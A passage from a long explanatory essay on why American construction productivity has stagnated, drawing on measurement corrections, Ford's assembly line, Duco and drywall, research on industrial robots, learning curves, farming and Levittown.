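The correction matters more for the best-known figure, the 40 per cent fall in value added per worker since 1970. Value added is output minus purchases from other firms, so any error in output is a larger percentage of value added. If statisticians record $99 of output when the true figure is $100, and correctly record $50 of purchases, they understate output by 1 per cent but value added by 2 per cent. Since value added is about half of construction's output, an error of 0.58 points a year in output becomes an error of more than 1 point in value added. Garcia and Molloy did not extend their calculation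 back to 1970, but an error of that size over the whole period would cancel nearly all of the decline. It is therefore much less certain that productivity fell by 40 per cent than that it did not grow.

Land prices add to the uncertainty about the earlier years. For houses built for sale, the Census Bureau estimates the value of the structure as a fixed 84 per cent of the sale price. If land's share of that price grows, the index counts some of the rise in land prices as a rise in building prices. Garcia and Molloy found no such growth for new houses between 2012 and 2019. A builders' survey also put the cost of a finished lot at a smaller share of the price in 2019 than in 1998, but neither source covers the 1970s and 1980s.

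Construction productivity has also grown slowly abroad, which makes a purely American measurement error unlikely. Garcia and Molloy cite a McKinsey study in which it grew by less than 1 per cent a year in 22 of 38 countries between 1995 and 2015. But statisticians everywhere struggle to compare the prices of buildings that are never quite alike, so different countries' figures could share some of the same errors.

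### Offices, roads and renovation

Before 1997, official statisticians deflated all nonresidential building, including offices and hospitals, with an average of the price index for single-family houses and a cost index from the Turner Construction Company. The economist Steven Allen argued in 1985 that poor deflators for nonresidential building, together with a shift towards single-family houses, could explain the slow productivity growth of 1968 to 1978. According to *What happened to construction productivity?*, an article in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, about half of the measured decline disappeared in Allen's work. The article adds that Allen's own price data may be wrong, because it is hard to tell whether a more expensive building is also a better one.

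BLS introduced separate price indexes for warehouses, schools, offices and industrial buildings between 2005 and 2007. Sveikauskas and colleagues compared them with the old proxy. The new indexes rose faster than the proxy until the end of 2012, so using the proxy would have overstated builders' productivity. They rose more slowly in 2013 and 2014, when the proxy would have understated it. The collapse and recovery of house prices probably explain the reversal. The comparison shows that the proxy was unreliable, but not that it consistently hid productivity growth.

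Better price indexes don't guarantee stable results either. Sveikauskas and colleagues initially found that output per hour in highway construction grew by 3.2 per cent a year between 2002 and 2014. Their later figures show no growth between 2002 and 2016. The two extra years don't explain the change, because in the later data productivity was already slightly below its 2002 level in 2014. The estimate of annual productivity growth in industrial building was revised up from 2.3 per cent to 5.3 per cent. The finding that apartment and factory builders became more productive while road builders did not is therefore less certain than the published growth rates suggest.

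Changes in the output mix can lower average productivity even when no crew has become slower, though they are not measurement errors. Allen estimated that shifts between kinds of building reduced construction productivity by 0.44 per cent a year from 1968 to 1978. Sveikauskas and colleagues held output per hour in all 31 construction industries at its 1987 level and recalculated the sector's average with the 2012 distribution of working hours. The average fell by about 10 per cent, equivalent to 0.41 per cent a year over the 25 years.

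That is nearly as large as the entire decline in Garcia and Molloy's published series, although the periods differ slightly. But adding all of it to their correction as growth that the statistics missed would be wrong, because hours shifted from general builders and heavy construction firms to specialist contractors. Some of the change may reflect which firms employed the workers rather than what they built.

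Renovation also distorts counts of new homes per employee, as Yield PRO's *Is land-use regulation holding back construction productivity?* notes. Goolsbee and Syverson's older series, which includes repair and remodelling workers, fell from 3.1 homes per employee in the early 1970s to 2.1 around 2000, a much steeper drop than in the later series that exclude those workers.

Renovation has less effect on productivity across the whole sector. Firms that specialise in remodelling houses increased their share of construction hours from 5.3 per cent in 1987 to 7.4 per cent in 2012. In 1987 their output per hour was about a quarter lower than that of contractors building new single-family houses. This shift of about two percentage points would lower the sector's average by only about half a per cent over 25 years. The true effect is probably larger, because plumbers, electricians and other specialists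 also work on renovations. Home improvements made up about a fifth of construction spending between 1987 and 2019, and Garcia and Molloy say their rising share may have lowered productivity but still needs study.

### How fast do crews work?

If buildings are too varied to compare, researchers can measure individual tasks using contractors' estimating guides, which list how much work a crew should complete in a day. *U.S. Construction Labor Productivity Trends, 1970-1998* (Haas, Borcherding and colleagues, 1999) followed six tasks through successive R.S. Means guides. The tasks were chosen to range from digging trenches by hand, where technology had changed little, to compacting soil with heavy rollers, where it had changed a great deal. The paper concluded that productivity rose in the 1980s and 1990s.

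However, they tracked labour costs as well as physical output, and named lower real wages as one of the two main reasons for the improvement. Lower wages make a wall cheaper without helping a carpenter frame it faster. Six tasks chosen for their variety also can't represent the whole industry.

Paul Goodrum, a member of that team, later led a much larger study. Garcia and Molloy report that it covered 200 tasks and found that labour productivity rose by an average of 31 per cent between 1976 and 1998, or about 1.2 per cent a year. But Potter compared 40 tasks in the R.S. Means guides for 1954, 1985 and 2003 and found that, on average, the amount of material workers installed per hour did not increase.

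Goodrum's team also used R.S. Means, along with two other guides, so the choice of tasks and years may explain much of the disagreement. Guide publishers don't design their figures for historical research. They revise a benchmark only when changes in working practices have made it unrealistic, so a gain may appear in the guide years after crews achieved it.

Even if Goodrum's estimate is right, builders could have become faster at each task without finishing buildings in fewer hours. Garcia and Molloy point out that the tasks change, and safety measures can add work to a job that otherwise looks the same. Measurements of whole houses support this explanation. Potter cites BLS figures showing that 100 square feet of new housing required 85 hours of labour in 1962 and 82 in 1969. Estimates based on current guides put the figure at about 86.5. The methods differ, so the small increase means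 little, but a gain of 31 per cent should be visible. If crews did become that much faster, each square foot must now involve more work.

Some of that additional work makes houses better, and a perfect price index would count it as output. Some of it may only satisfy rules or compensate for poor coordination. Building a single-family house also took longer, 7.0 months in 2019 compared with 6.2 months in the mid-1980s. Garcia and Molloy found that construction times lengthened even after they adjusted for size and location, at least from 1999 on.

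### Computers in the factory figures

In manufacturing, by contrast, measured productivity can overstate how much faster workers have become at making things. Suppose a factory makes as many computers as last year, with the same workers and at the same price, but each computer is twice as powerful. A quality-adjusted price index may record that the price has halved and output has therefore doubled. The computers are better, but the workers don't assemble them any faster. Construction statistics don't make a comparable adjustment when houses get better windows.

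This adjustment greatly affects the total because computers improved so quickly, and it helps explain why computer makers have the best productivity record of any industry. The economist Susan Houseman has argued that the computer industry accounts for much of the apparent growth in American factory output, and that most other manufacturers grew far less.

Nondurable manufacturing, which includes food, chemicals and paper, provides a rough test because it contains no computers. In the BLS figures that Garcia and Molloy reproduce, its productivity grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1987 to 2019, compared with 2.9 per cent in durable manufacturing. It is an imperfect substitute for manufacturing without computers, since it also leaves out cars, aircraft and machinery. Combining it with their correction for construction shows how far both adjustments could narrow the gap:

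| Comparison, 1987–2019 | Manufacturing, % a year | Construction, % a year | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing and published construction | About 2.4 | –0.45 | About 2.9 |
| All manufacturing and corrected construction | About 2.4 | 0.13 | About 2.3 |
| Nondurable manufacturing and corrected construction | 1.7 | 0.13 | About 1.6 |

The two adjustments remove about 45 per cent of the annual gap. The remaining 1.6 percentage points a year still compound to a large difference over 32 years, with output per hour rising by about 70 per cent in nondurable manufacturing and by 4 per cent in construction.

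Carmaking and homebuilding can be compared over a longer period without adjusting for quality. The number of cars made per worker has risen fivefold since 1939, without counting airbags, air conditioning or longer-lasting engines. Homebuilders' output per worker has stayed flat. Measuring it by floor area would improve that record, but houses would have had to become five times as large to match the carmakers' gain.

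## How did factories raise output per worker, and how much did robots add?

American factories raised output per worker mainly by arranging work so that people and simple machines could repeat the same operation thousands of times. About two thirds of the rise in manufacturing productivity since 1939 had happened by 1987, when robots were still scarce. Economists disagree about how much of the later growth came from robots.

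### Ford's assembly line

Workers assembled Henry Ford's first cars at one spot on the floor and carried the parts there, "in exactly the same way that one builds a house", as Ford wrote in his memoir *My Life and Work* (1922). The company then changed the process in steps that built on one another.

The first step for car factories was to make parts identical. When parts vary, workers have to file some of them to fit, so nobody can predict how long a car will take. With identical parts, each job takes about the same time on every car, so managers can divide the work into short tasks of equal length.

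Around April 1913 the company did this with the flywheel magneto, which made the current for the engine's spark. Until then, one person had assembled each whole magneto. Managers split the job into 29 operations along a line, which cut the labour per magneto to 13 minutes 10 seconds. Raising the line by eight inches cut it to seven minutes, and adjusting the speed cut it to five. The engineers tried 60 inches a minute, which was too fast, and 18, which was too slow, before settling on 44.

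On at least one factory job, most of the time saved came from ending unnecessary movement, although repetition also makes people quicker. Workers took about three minutes to assemble each piston and rod. A foreman with a stopwatch found that they spent four hours of every nine-hour day walking to fetch materials and put finished pieces aside. He divided the job into three parts and put slides on the benches so that workers could stay in place. The time per assembly fell to about 1 minute 18 seconds. Eliminating the walking would account for about three quarters of that saving.

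The chassis was a bigger test. Assembling one in a fixed place took 12 hours 28 minutes of labour. In the first experiment, a rope and windlass dragged the chassis along a 250-foot line while six assemblers walked beside it, picking up parts from piles along the way. That cut the time to 5 hours 50 minutes. According to Assembly Magazine, engineers had doubled the length of the line by December 1913. They started a chain conveyor in January 1914, then spent four months adjusting the line's height and speed. By the end, they had divided the job into 45 operations, and it took 1 hour 33 minutes.

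| Job | Labour time before | Labour time after | Output per hour of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flywheel magneto | 14 to 20 minutes | 5 minutes | × 3 to 4 |
| Piston and rod | 3 minutes 5 seconds | About 1 minute 18 seconds | × 2.4 |
| Engine | 9 hours 54 minutes | 5 hours 56 minutes | × 1.7 |
| Chassis | 12 hours 28 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | × 8 |

These figures are hours of labour per unit. The interval between finished cars was far shorter. In April 1914, three lines at Highland Park produced more than 1,200 chassis in eight hours, or about one every 24 seconds, according to *Ford Model T Chassis on Assembly Line at the Highland Park Plant*, a photograph record from The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan. Some accounts, including the museum's article *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (2021), mistake the 93 minutes for this interval.

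Some of Ford's own figures are also inconsistent. He says that one worker took about 20 minutes to make a magneto and made 35 to 40 in a nine-hour day, but that output works out to about 14 minutes each. He also says that 28 men together made 175 piston assemblies a day, but at three minutes each, one man could make that many. A comparison for the whole company gives a more cautious estimate. In 1903, Ford's workers only assembled the cars. Ford estimated that with as many workers per car as in that year, making 4,000 cars a day would have taken more than 200,000 people. The company did it with fewer than 50,000, who by then were also making many of the parts.

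### Volume and small improvements

Dividing a job into simple motions also made it easier to mechanise. Riveting the arms to a crankcase, the housing at the bottom of the engine, used to take twelve men, six holding the hammers and six holding the castings. *My Life and Work* describes an automatic press that let one operator do five times as much as all twelve, a sixtyfold gain in output per worker.

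Such a machine is worth buying only if it will do the same job many times. Suppose a press costs $100,000 and saves $1 of labour on each car. Ford made 1.8 million Model Ts in 1923, so the press would pay for itself in about three weeks. At a company making 1,000 cars a year, it would take a century. According to The Henry Ford museum, lower costs also let Ford cut the price, to as little as $260, which brought in more buyers and justified further cost-cutting.

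Few products reach such volumes. Potter notes that Americans buy about 15 million cars and 100 billion aluminium cans a year, while builders complete only about a million single-family homes.

High volume makes tiny improvements worthwhile too. Saving five seconds on a job that workers do 1,200 times a day frees 100 minutes of labour. The job also recurs often enough for an engineer to try a change in the morning and measure its effect by the afternoon. Economists call the result a learning curve, in which the cost of each unit falls as a producer makes more of them. In *Where are my damn learning curves?*, Potter stresses that this curve is the sum of many improvements. A process that changes with every unit therefore loses much of the benefit.

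### Electric motors and the layout of factories

Steam power made it difficult to arrange machines in the best order. One large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and leather belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Managers had to place machines where the shaft could drive them, even if parts then travelled back and forth across the building. The shaft also had to turn even when only one machine was running.

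At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor that turned the same shafts, and gained little. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, and use the space once filled by shafts and belts for cranes and skylights.

American factories took decades to switch to electric motors. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reports that motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the factories' mechanical power in 1899 and about half two decades later. Manufacturing's TFP growth then accelerated sharply in the 1920s, and David found that the spread of motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration. Some of that half may be due to assembly lines, which spread in the same years. The two effects are hard to separate because motors made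 the new layouts practical.

### Car paint and drywall

Factories and building sites can gain very different amounts from similar inventions. In *Comparing process improvement in manufacturing and construction* (2022), Potter compares Duco with drywall. Duco was a quick-drying car lacquer that DuPont developed in the early 1920s, and drywall is the paper-covered gypsum sheeting that lines most American homes.

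| | Cars | Interior walls |
|---|---|---|
| Old finish | Coloured paint in many thin coats | Wet plaster on wooden strips, in several coats |
| Time to finish | 2 to 4 weeks | Several weeks |
| New finish | Duco | Drywall |
| Time to finish | One 8-hour shift | Several days |

Duco eliminated a third of the painting steps and three 24-hour drying periods, but it cut the labour needed to finish a car body by only 15 per cent. Its greater benefit was to the rest of the factory. DuPont's company history, quoted in UtahRails' *DuPont Paint Information*, describes finishing as a bottleneck in mass production. If a plant makes 1,000 cars a day and painting takes two weeks, 14,000 unfinished cars are waiting at any moment, and Potter estimates that storing them indoors would have taken 20 acres. Once cars left the paint shop within a day, the company could use that space, and the money tied up in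 unfinished cars, for other things.

Drywall moved only part of the work of plastering into a factory. The newsletter post *Drywall* quotes the writer Yassine Meskhout as saying that a skilled plasterer took a week or two to plaster a typical home. Drywall sheets are cheap and uniform, and they come from the factory flat and dry, so the installer only has to fasten them up and hide the joints. But the joints need several layers of wet compound, and each layer has to dry, so the work on site still takes days.

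Builders also have less reason than carmakers to remove the remaining drying delay. An American house takes about seven months to build, and a drying wall needs no extra storage because it is already in place. Saving several days gets the builder paid slightly sooner but doesn't speed up a whole production line. Carmakers kept improving their paint after Duco, while builders still apply drywall compound in layers.

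Faster alternatives to drywall exist, but they cost too much. Potter puts drywall at about $1.50 per square foot, including installation and finishing, and PVC panels at about $3.50 for the material alone. A 1,000-square-foot home needs 3,000 to 4,000 square feet of wall and ceiling covering. For 3,500 square feet, the panels would cost about $12,000 before installation, compared with about $5,000 for finished drywall. Even factories that make sections of houses mostly use drywall, although its slow drying holds up the line. They make perhaps ten sections a day, too few to recover the extra cost of a faster material.

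The comparison shows how the value of a faster step depends on the process around it. In a continuous, high-volume process, a faster step can remove a limit on the whole plant's output, but when seven months of other work surround the step, most of the benefit is the labour saved on it. A single pair of products can't establish a general rule, and building codes and plasterers' unions also slowed drywall's adoption.

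### How factories suited simple robots

In 1961, General Motors installed the first industrial robot, the Unimate, at a plant in New Jersey. It lifted hot metal castings out of a die-casting machine. The robot had no camera and followed a stored list of movements, which was enough because the machine always opened in the same place with the same casting inside.

Ford had asked for much the same arrangement half a century earlier, to save human effort. One of his assembly rules was that a worker should put each finished part "always in the same place", within easy reach of the next worker. An assembly line organised for people repeating one motion was therefore already close to what a robot without sight needed.

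Engineers completed the structured environment by adding fixtures, fences, feeders that turn small parts to face the same way before the robot picks them up, and gates that stop the robot when someone opens them, so that it doesn't need to recognise a person. A carmaker can spread the cost of this equipment over hundreds of thousands of identical bodies. In Keller's *Construction 'jealous' of other sectors' robots. Are 'co-bots' the answer?*, Aviad Almagor of Trimble, a construction technology company, said that carmakers "have an easier task to solve because the production line is the same".

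Factories had also automated many jobs without robots. By the early 1920s, Ford had a machine that dipped, coated and carried off a rear axle in 13 seconds after a worker had hung it on a moving chain, but the machine could do nothing else. A robot's advantage is that a manufacturer can reprogram it when the product changes, so it competes with special-purpose machines as well as with workers.

### When robots became common

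Robots arrived too late to explain most of manufacturing's long rise in output per worker. In 1980, nearly two decades after the first Unimate, American factories had only a few thousand robots and almost 19 million workers.

Factory output per worker rose tenfold between 1939 and 2022. The official growth rates since 1987 compound to slightly more than a doubling, which leaves a factor of nearly five for the earlier years. On a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally, about two thirds of the rise came before 1987. This split is approximate because the tenfold figure is per worker, while the official rates are per hour. The growth after 1987 also partly reflects better computers rather than faster production.

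Robots are now common in manufacturing. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the world's stock of industrial robots at 5 million at the end of 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, and the federation, the industry's trade body, expects them to install 806,000 in 2029.

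| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | –19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | –1% |
| Germany | Fewer than 25,000 | –8% |

Robots are concentrated in a few industries. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) cites the federation's figures for China: 96,400 new robots in electrical and electronics plants, 78,900 in the car industry, and 78,700 in metal and machinery. Together these industries accounted for 72 per cent of China's installations.

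The federation's announcement has no separate count for construction, and the federation covers many building-site machines in its separate survey of service robots. *Robots at Work?* (Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, 2021) examined robot use from 1993 to 2007 in the countries with comparable data. Manufacturing industries added an average of 1.967 robots per million hours worked, while five other sectors, including construction, farming and mining, added 0.084. If a full-time worker puts in 2,000 hours a year, that is one added robot for about every 250 workers in manufacturing and about every 6,000 in the other sectors.

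### Estimates of what robots added

The best-known estimate of robots' contribution is fairly large. In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 to see whether those that added more robots per hour worked had faster productivity growth. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, and in a summary published by the London School of Economics they put this at one sixth of all labour productivity growth over the period. They also found that robots raised total factor productivity and lowered prices, which suggests that they did more than replace wages with equipment costs.

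Comparing industries by how many robots they use could mislead, because growth may lead an industry to buy robots. Graetz and Michaels therefore measured how suitable each industry was for robots before it had many. They used the share of its American working hours in 1980 that went to occupations robots could later replace, and how much of its work involved reaching and handling. Industries with more replaceable work later gained more robots and became more productive. They had not grown unusually fast before robots arrived, so an earlier advantage is less likely to explain the result.

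Bekhtiar and colleagues reran the analysis and found that its result depended on comparing factories with sectors that hardly used robots. In the full sample, the industries that added the most robots raised output per hour by almost twice the factor of those that added the fewest. Among manufacturing industries alone, the difference was about 2 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. If car plants improved faster than schools or building sites for any other reason, the original estimate of robots' effect could have included that difference.

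The original study adds to this problem by using each industry's rank in robots added instead of the number added. Moving from near the bottom of the ranking to the middle therefore counts as much as moving from the middle to near the top, even though the first is a difference of 0.087 robots per million hours and the second is 7.823, almost 90 times as large. The measure of reaching and handling also fails within manufacturing, where industries with more of this work added fewer robots.

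But Bekhtiar and colleagues' estimate for manufacturing is too imprecise to rule out an effect about half as large as the one in the full sample. When they also adjusted for the age of the workforce and women's share of it, robots again had a significant positive effect on labour productivity and TFP within manufacturing. The case for adjusting for age is that industries with ageing workers have more reason to automate, though the workforce's age may also affect productivity directly.

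Other research mostly agrees that robots raise productivity. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a systematic review, identified six studies of the question, including the one by Graetz and Michaels, and all six found a positive effect. These findings are weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because studies that compare industries across countries use the same federation data, with the same lopsided distribution of robots.

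The size of the original estimate is harder to accept than its direction. An extra 0.36 percentage points of growth a year compounds to about 5 per cent over 14 years, across whole economies. Even if every sector had added robots as fast as manufacturing did, there would have been only about four more robots for every 1,000 workers. To produce that gain by replacing labour alone, each robot would have had to do the work of about a dozen people. Robots can also reduce waste, improve quality and run through the night, and companies often reorganise a whole line when they install them. These benefits could explain part of the rest of the estimated gain. The remainder may come from other improvements in manufacturing that the method attributed to robots.

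### Robots during the manufacturing slowdown

American manufacturing productivity has barely grown since about 2010 while the number of robots has kept rising, so more robots do not guarantee productivity growth. Bekhtiar and colleagues also found no significant effect of robots across countries from 2008 to 2015, whether or not they included sectors outside manufacturing. They could not adjust those results for the age of the workforce, an adjustment that had restored the effect in the earlier period.

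Nobody knows how productivity would have changed without robots, so the slowdown doesn't show that they failed. Productivity growth in computer manufacturing collapsed after 2007 for reasons that may have nothing to do with robots, and the financial crisis left many factories with less to make. The worldwide boom in robots is also mostly in China, which installed 59 per cent of the world's new robots in 2025, and robots there can't raise output per hour in American factories.

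American installations are too few to offset a broad slowdown. The 38,500 robots installed in 2025 were about three for every 1,000 manufacturing workers. If each did the work of two people, they would raise output per worker by about 0.6 per cent. The true gain is probably smaller, because some new robots only replace old ones. Worldwide, the stock grew by about 400,000 in a year when factories installed more than 600,000, so roughly three in ten were replacements. If the same share applied in America, the gain would be about 0.4 per cent, whereas manufacturing productivity grew by 3.7 per cent a year in the 1990s.

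## Do irregular tasks and changing sites explain construction's record?

Irregular work helps explain why construction productivity has grown slowly, but not why it fell after 1970. The usual argument is that producers raise output per hour by repeating the same work in controlled conditions, as Ford did. Building sites allow little repetition or control, so construction falls behind manufacturing.

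Each premise has a counterexample. American farmers work outdoors on uneven ground, yet their output per hour has risen more than manufacturers' has. Between 1940 and 1970, American builders raised their productivity quickly on ordinary building sites.

### What makes building sites irregular

Both land and building rules vary from site to site. Potter notes that soil, temperature, wind and earthquake risk change from region to region, and that around 20,000 local authorities issue building permits in the United States. Builders can't foresee some of this variation. Ballard and Howell (1998), in *What Kind of Production is Construction?*, point out that builders often can't determine soil conditions precisely before they start work. Officials also have discretion in applying building codes, so a builder who has read the rules may still not know what an inspector will require.

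A site also keeps changing during the job. Ballard and Howell classify construction as "fixed position manufacturing", in which the product becomes too large to move past the workers, so the workers move through the product. Each crew therefore starts in a place that another crew has just altered. The order of work on a concrete foundation is fixed, because workers must dig the trench and place the steel before they pour the concrete. But when pipefitters finish in one part of a building, the electricians who follow them still have to decide where to begin.

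Production runs are short too. American builders complete only about one single-family home for every 15 cars sold, and they spread those homes across many designs and thousands of places. Factories can't easily pool this demand because building parts are bulky and, according to Potter, rarely worth shipping further than a day's drive. Finally, the firms on a building site usually work together for only one project, so a crew that has learned to work well with another may never see it again.

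Lauri Koskela, a researcher in construction management, reduced these features to three "peculiarities": production on site, one-of-a-kind products and temporary organisations. In *Revisiting the Three Peculiarities of Production in Construction*, Vrijhoef and Koskela (2005) argue that each leads to the next. A building is fixed to the ground, so much of the work has to happen there. Every site has its own physical and legal conditions, so every building is partly unique, and a unique building seems to need its own combination of firms. But they add that temporary teams often reflect managers' habits more than objective need. A developer can hire the same contractors for buildings on different sites.

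Construction shares most of these features with other industries. Shipbuilders and aircraft makers also send crews through a large, half-finished product. Ballard and Howell think construction is distinctive because it combines this kind of assembly with a product that can't leave its site. Economists got their first learning curve from aircraft manufacturing. In 1936, Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by 20 per cent each time total production doubled, as *Where are my damn learning curves?* recounts. Crews that move through a product can therefore still improve, at least when the next product is much the same.

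### Hanging a sheet of drywall

*Design-Fabrication Interface* (Everett, 1993) divides construction work into levels of detail. Installing a drywall partition is an "activity". It consists of "basic tasks" such as measuring and positioning, which in turn consist of "elemental motions" such as reaching and grasping. In a factory with repetitive work, engineers plan down to the motions, whereas in construction, architects and engineers specify the activity and the worker on site decides how to do it.

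Suppose the drawings show a wall lined with eight-foot sheets of drywall. The studs, the upright timbers behind the sheets, should stand 16 inches apart from centre to centre, so the end of a sheet should land on the middle of the sixth stud along. A stud is an inch and a half wide, which leaves three quarters of an inch for fastening each of the two sheets that meet there. If the framer put that stud an inch out of place, one of the sheets has nothing behind its edge. The installer cuts the sheet to end on a different stud, or screws a strip of timber to the side of this one, and carries on. Nobody revises the drawings, and the installer may soon forget the change.

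The same wall will probably need several more decisions of this kind. Everett's basic tasks help to separate them:

| Basic task | In a factory | On the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Engineers set the sequence once for every unit | The installer chooses where the joints will fall and which sheet goes up first |
| Measure | A fixture sets the size | The installer measures the gap, which may be wider at the top than at the bottom |
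| Position | Clamps hold the part in the same place each time | The installer cuts holes for the sockets and works the sheet around a protruding pipe |
| Connect | A machine drives screws at set points | The installer finds the studs and avoids the pipes and cables between them |
| Inspect | A gauge checks the same points on every unit | The installer spots a bowed stud and planes it down before it makes the wall bulge |

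Everett observed that cycles of construction work are similar but not identical. The thirtieth sheet is much like the twenty-ninth, but it goes in a different place and the installer has to stand differently to lift it. In *Advancing Improvisation in Human-Robot Construction Collaboration*, Atibila, Kamat and Menassa (2026) call such work "quasi-repetitive". According to research they cite, when something interrupts the work, a foreperson typically improvises a new plan and the crew carries it out.

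Economists make a similar distinction between routine and non-routine tasks. In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane defined a routine task as one that a machine can do by following explicit rules. In a non-routine task, people use judgement that nobody has turned into rules. Hanging drywall is non-routine in this sense, even though it requires no degree and the installer may do it all day. Autor later connected the idea to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell.

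Whether a task is routine depends partly on its setting. Autor noted that engineers often simplify a machine's surroundings until it can work by fixed rules. Fastening drywall to a frame is close to routine if a machine has spaced the studs exactly and the frame is lying flat on a table. What counts as routine also changes as technology improves. The 2003 paper, for example, described truck driving as non-routine work.

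Construction leaves so much to the worker that new methods are expensive to introduce. Potter points out that builders rely on sparse drawings and on knowledge that the trades share but seldom write down. Anyone with a better way to build a wall has to pay for more detailed drawings and for training. If the crew then runs into a problem that would have been easy to handle with the old method, the whole project may go over budget.

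### Learning that keeps starting again

Builders get faster when they repeat the same work. *Where are my damn learning curves?* describes a 1965 United Nations report that collected studies from a dozen countries of repetitive site work, such as identical buildings and repeated floor plans. In most cases the work became more efficient as it went on.

But builders easily lose these gains. On one concrete building, productivity fell back after the site closed for a week at Easter. On a series of identical apartment blocks, it slipped a little each time work began on a new block. Most projects involve a bigger break, with a new design, site, owner and team all at once.

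A standard learning curve shows how much the length of the run could matter:

*hours for the nth house = hours for the first house × b^(log₂ n)*

Here *b* is the fraction of the hours that remains after each doubling of output. Suppose the first house takes 1,000 hours and *b* is 0.9:

| House | Doublings since the first | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1,000 |
| 8th | 3 | 729 |
| 64th | 6 | 531 |
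| 1,024th | 10 | 349 |

A builder who starts afresh after every eight houses never gets below 729 hours. The industry's productivity can therefore stay flat for decades even though every crew learns. Real learning curves often level off, so the last row is probably too optimistic. But short runs allow only the first few doublings in the number of houses built, and long runs soon go beyond those.

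Lost learning is still too small to explain most of the gap with manufacturing. The United States had about 45 million homes in 1950 and has built more than 100 million since, which is fewer than two doublings. If the whole industry had kept everything it learned and cut costs by 10 per cent with each doubling, costs would have fallen by only about a sixth. Even at the 20 per cent Wright found for aircraft, labour per home would have fallen by about 31 per cent, raising output per hour by about 45 per cent. Manufacturing's labour productivity rose more than ninefold, so factories must have gained a great deal from new machines, materials and products as well as from practice.

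The two calculations give such different results because they start from different numbers of houses already built. A builder with a new design reaches ten doublings after about a thousand houses, whereas an industry that has already built 45 million needs decades for each doubling. Long runs can therefore give a single builder a big advantage, but the industry as a whole has less to gain from passing on its experience.

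### How farmers raised productivity outdoors

Farming is the strongest counterexample to the idea that productivity growth needs controlled conditions. By McKinsey's measure, farm productivity rose about sixteenfold between 1947 and 2010, even though farmers have to deal with weather, slopes and soil that varies within a single field. Vrijhoef and Koskela acknowledge in a footnote that researchers define construction's peculiarities by comparing it with factories, and that a comparison with agriculture or mining would probably lead to different results.

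Farmers raised their output per hour in two ways, and the gains multiplied. Better seed, fertiliser and pesticides raised the harvest from each acre, and average American corn yields roughly quadrupled between the late 1940s and 2010. Bigger tractors and combine harvesters let one person work far more land. If yield per acre and acres worked per hour each rise fourfold, output per hour rises sixteenfold. This only illustrates how the gain could arise, because corn is one crop and McKinsey measured value added rather than bushels.

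Farmers didn't have to control the weather for any of this, but they removed much of the variation that their machines couldn't handle. They drained and levelled fields, merged small ones and planted in straight, evenly spaced rows. Plant breeders developed crops that grew to a similar height and ripened together, and tomatoes tough enough for a machine to pick.

Harvesting field crops also takes less precision than building. A combine that cuts the stalks two inches too high loses very little grain, but a drywall sheet two inches out of place leaves a gap in the wall. The combine also performs one operation over hundreds of acres, whereas a house needs small amounts of many kinds of work. Farming is more like construction when the crop needs careful handling. Strawberries, for example, bruise easily and don't all ripen at once, so growers still depend largely on people to pick them.

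The comparison narrows the explanation, since working outdoors on uneven ground isn't enough to hold an industry back. Producers struggle when they can't find a single operation that is both large enough to justify a machine and tolerant enough of error for the machine to do it.

Even this narrower version does not fit roadbuilding well. Roadbuilding is perhaps the kind of construction most like farming, since heavy machines pass over long strips of ground doing much the same thing. If irregular tasks were the main obstacle, productivity should have grown faster in roadbuilding than in housebuilding. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found the reverse. Roadbuilding productivity did not grow between 2002 and 2016, and it fell once the agency included subcontractors' hours.

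### How Levitt made site work repetitive

Large American builders showed after the Second World War that they could create repetition on building sites, which weakens the other premise, that sites offer little of it. This is one reason D'Amico and colleagues reject the idea that homebuilding is inherently unable to improve.

The best-known of these builders was Levitt & Sons, which began turning potato fields on Long Island into Levittown in 1947. *The Pioneering “Levittowner”* (Rybczynski, 2017) reports that the firm built 17,400 houses there in five years. William Levitt, who had put up barracks for the US Navy during the war, divided the building of a house into 26 steps and gave each step to a separate team. Trucks dropped bundles of lumber and pipe every 100 feet, according to Fortune's *A home of one's own* (2006). Time magazine, reporting while the work was under way, described crews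 of two or three who then arrived, did their one job and went on to the next plot. Levitt compared the method to a car factory in reverse. Hofstra University's *Home Manufacturing* quotes him as saying that "the men move and the product stood still".

The scheme removed many of the irregularities of ordinary building. All the houses stood on one tract, so the ground and climate hardly varied. They had no basements, which reduced the digging. The company offered one basic plan at a time, with small differences in colour and façade, so it could order precut lumber and identical parts. Crews stayed together from house to house. Levitt paid them per completed house, and they worked weekends and holidays to make up time lost to bad weather.

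Builders around San Francisco, including David Bohannon, had developed much of the method before Levitt, with precut timber, some preassembly and crews working in a planned sequence. Levitt said that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this before him.

Accounts of Levittown tend to focus on its speed, which is a poor guide to its productivity. Time reported a new house every 15 minutes, and Rybczynski repeats the company's boast of one every 11 minutes. The peak of 36 houses a day reported by Fortune matches the slower figure if the working day lasted nine hours. The average over five years was much lower, at about 14 houses per working day. None of these figures accounts for the number of people at work. Even if each house took 800 hours of labour, the company could have finished 36 a day with 3,600 people on eight-hour shifts.

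### Was Levittown too unusual to matter?

Someone who blames irregular sites can reply that very few builders had Levitt's opportunities. Before the war, 86 per cent of builders put up no more than two houses a year, and 60 per cent built only one, according to a history of the Levitts quoted in Legally Sociable's *The small scale of American homebuilding prior to World War Two* (2025). Only six firms in the country built as many as 25 houses a year in Levitt's price range, while his company averaged more than 200. After the war, Levittown added about 3,500 houses a year to a national total of well over a million, which is too few to have caused the national rise in homes per worker.

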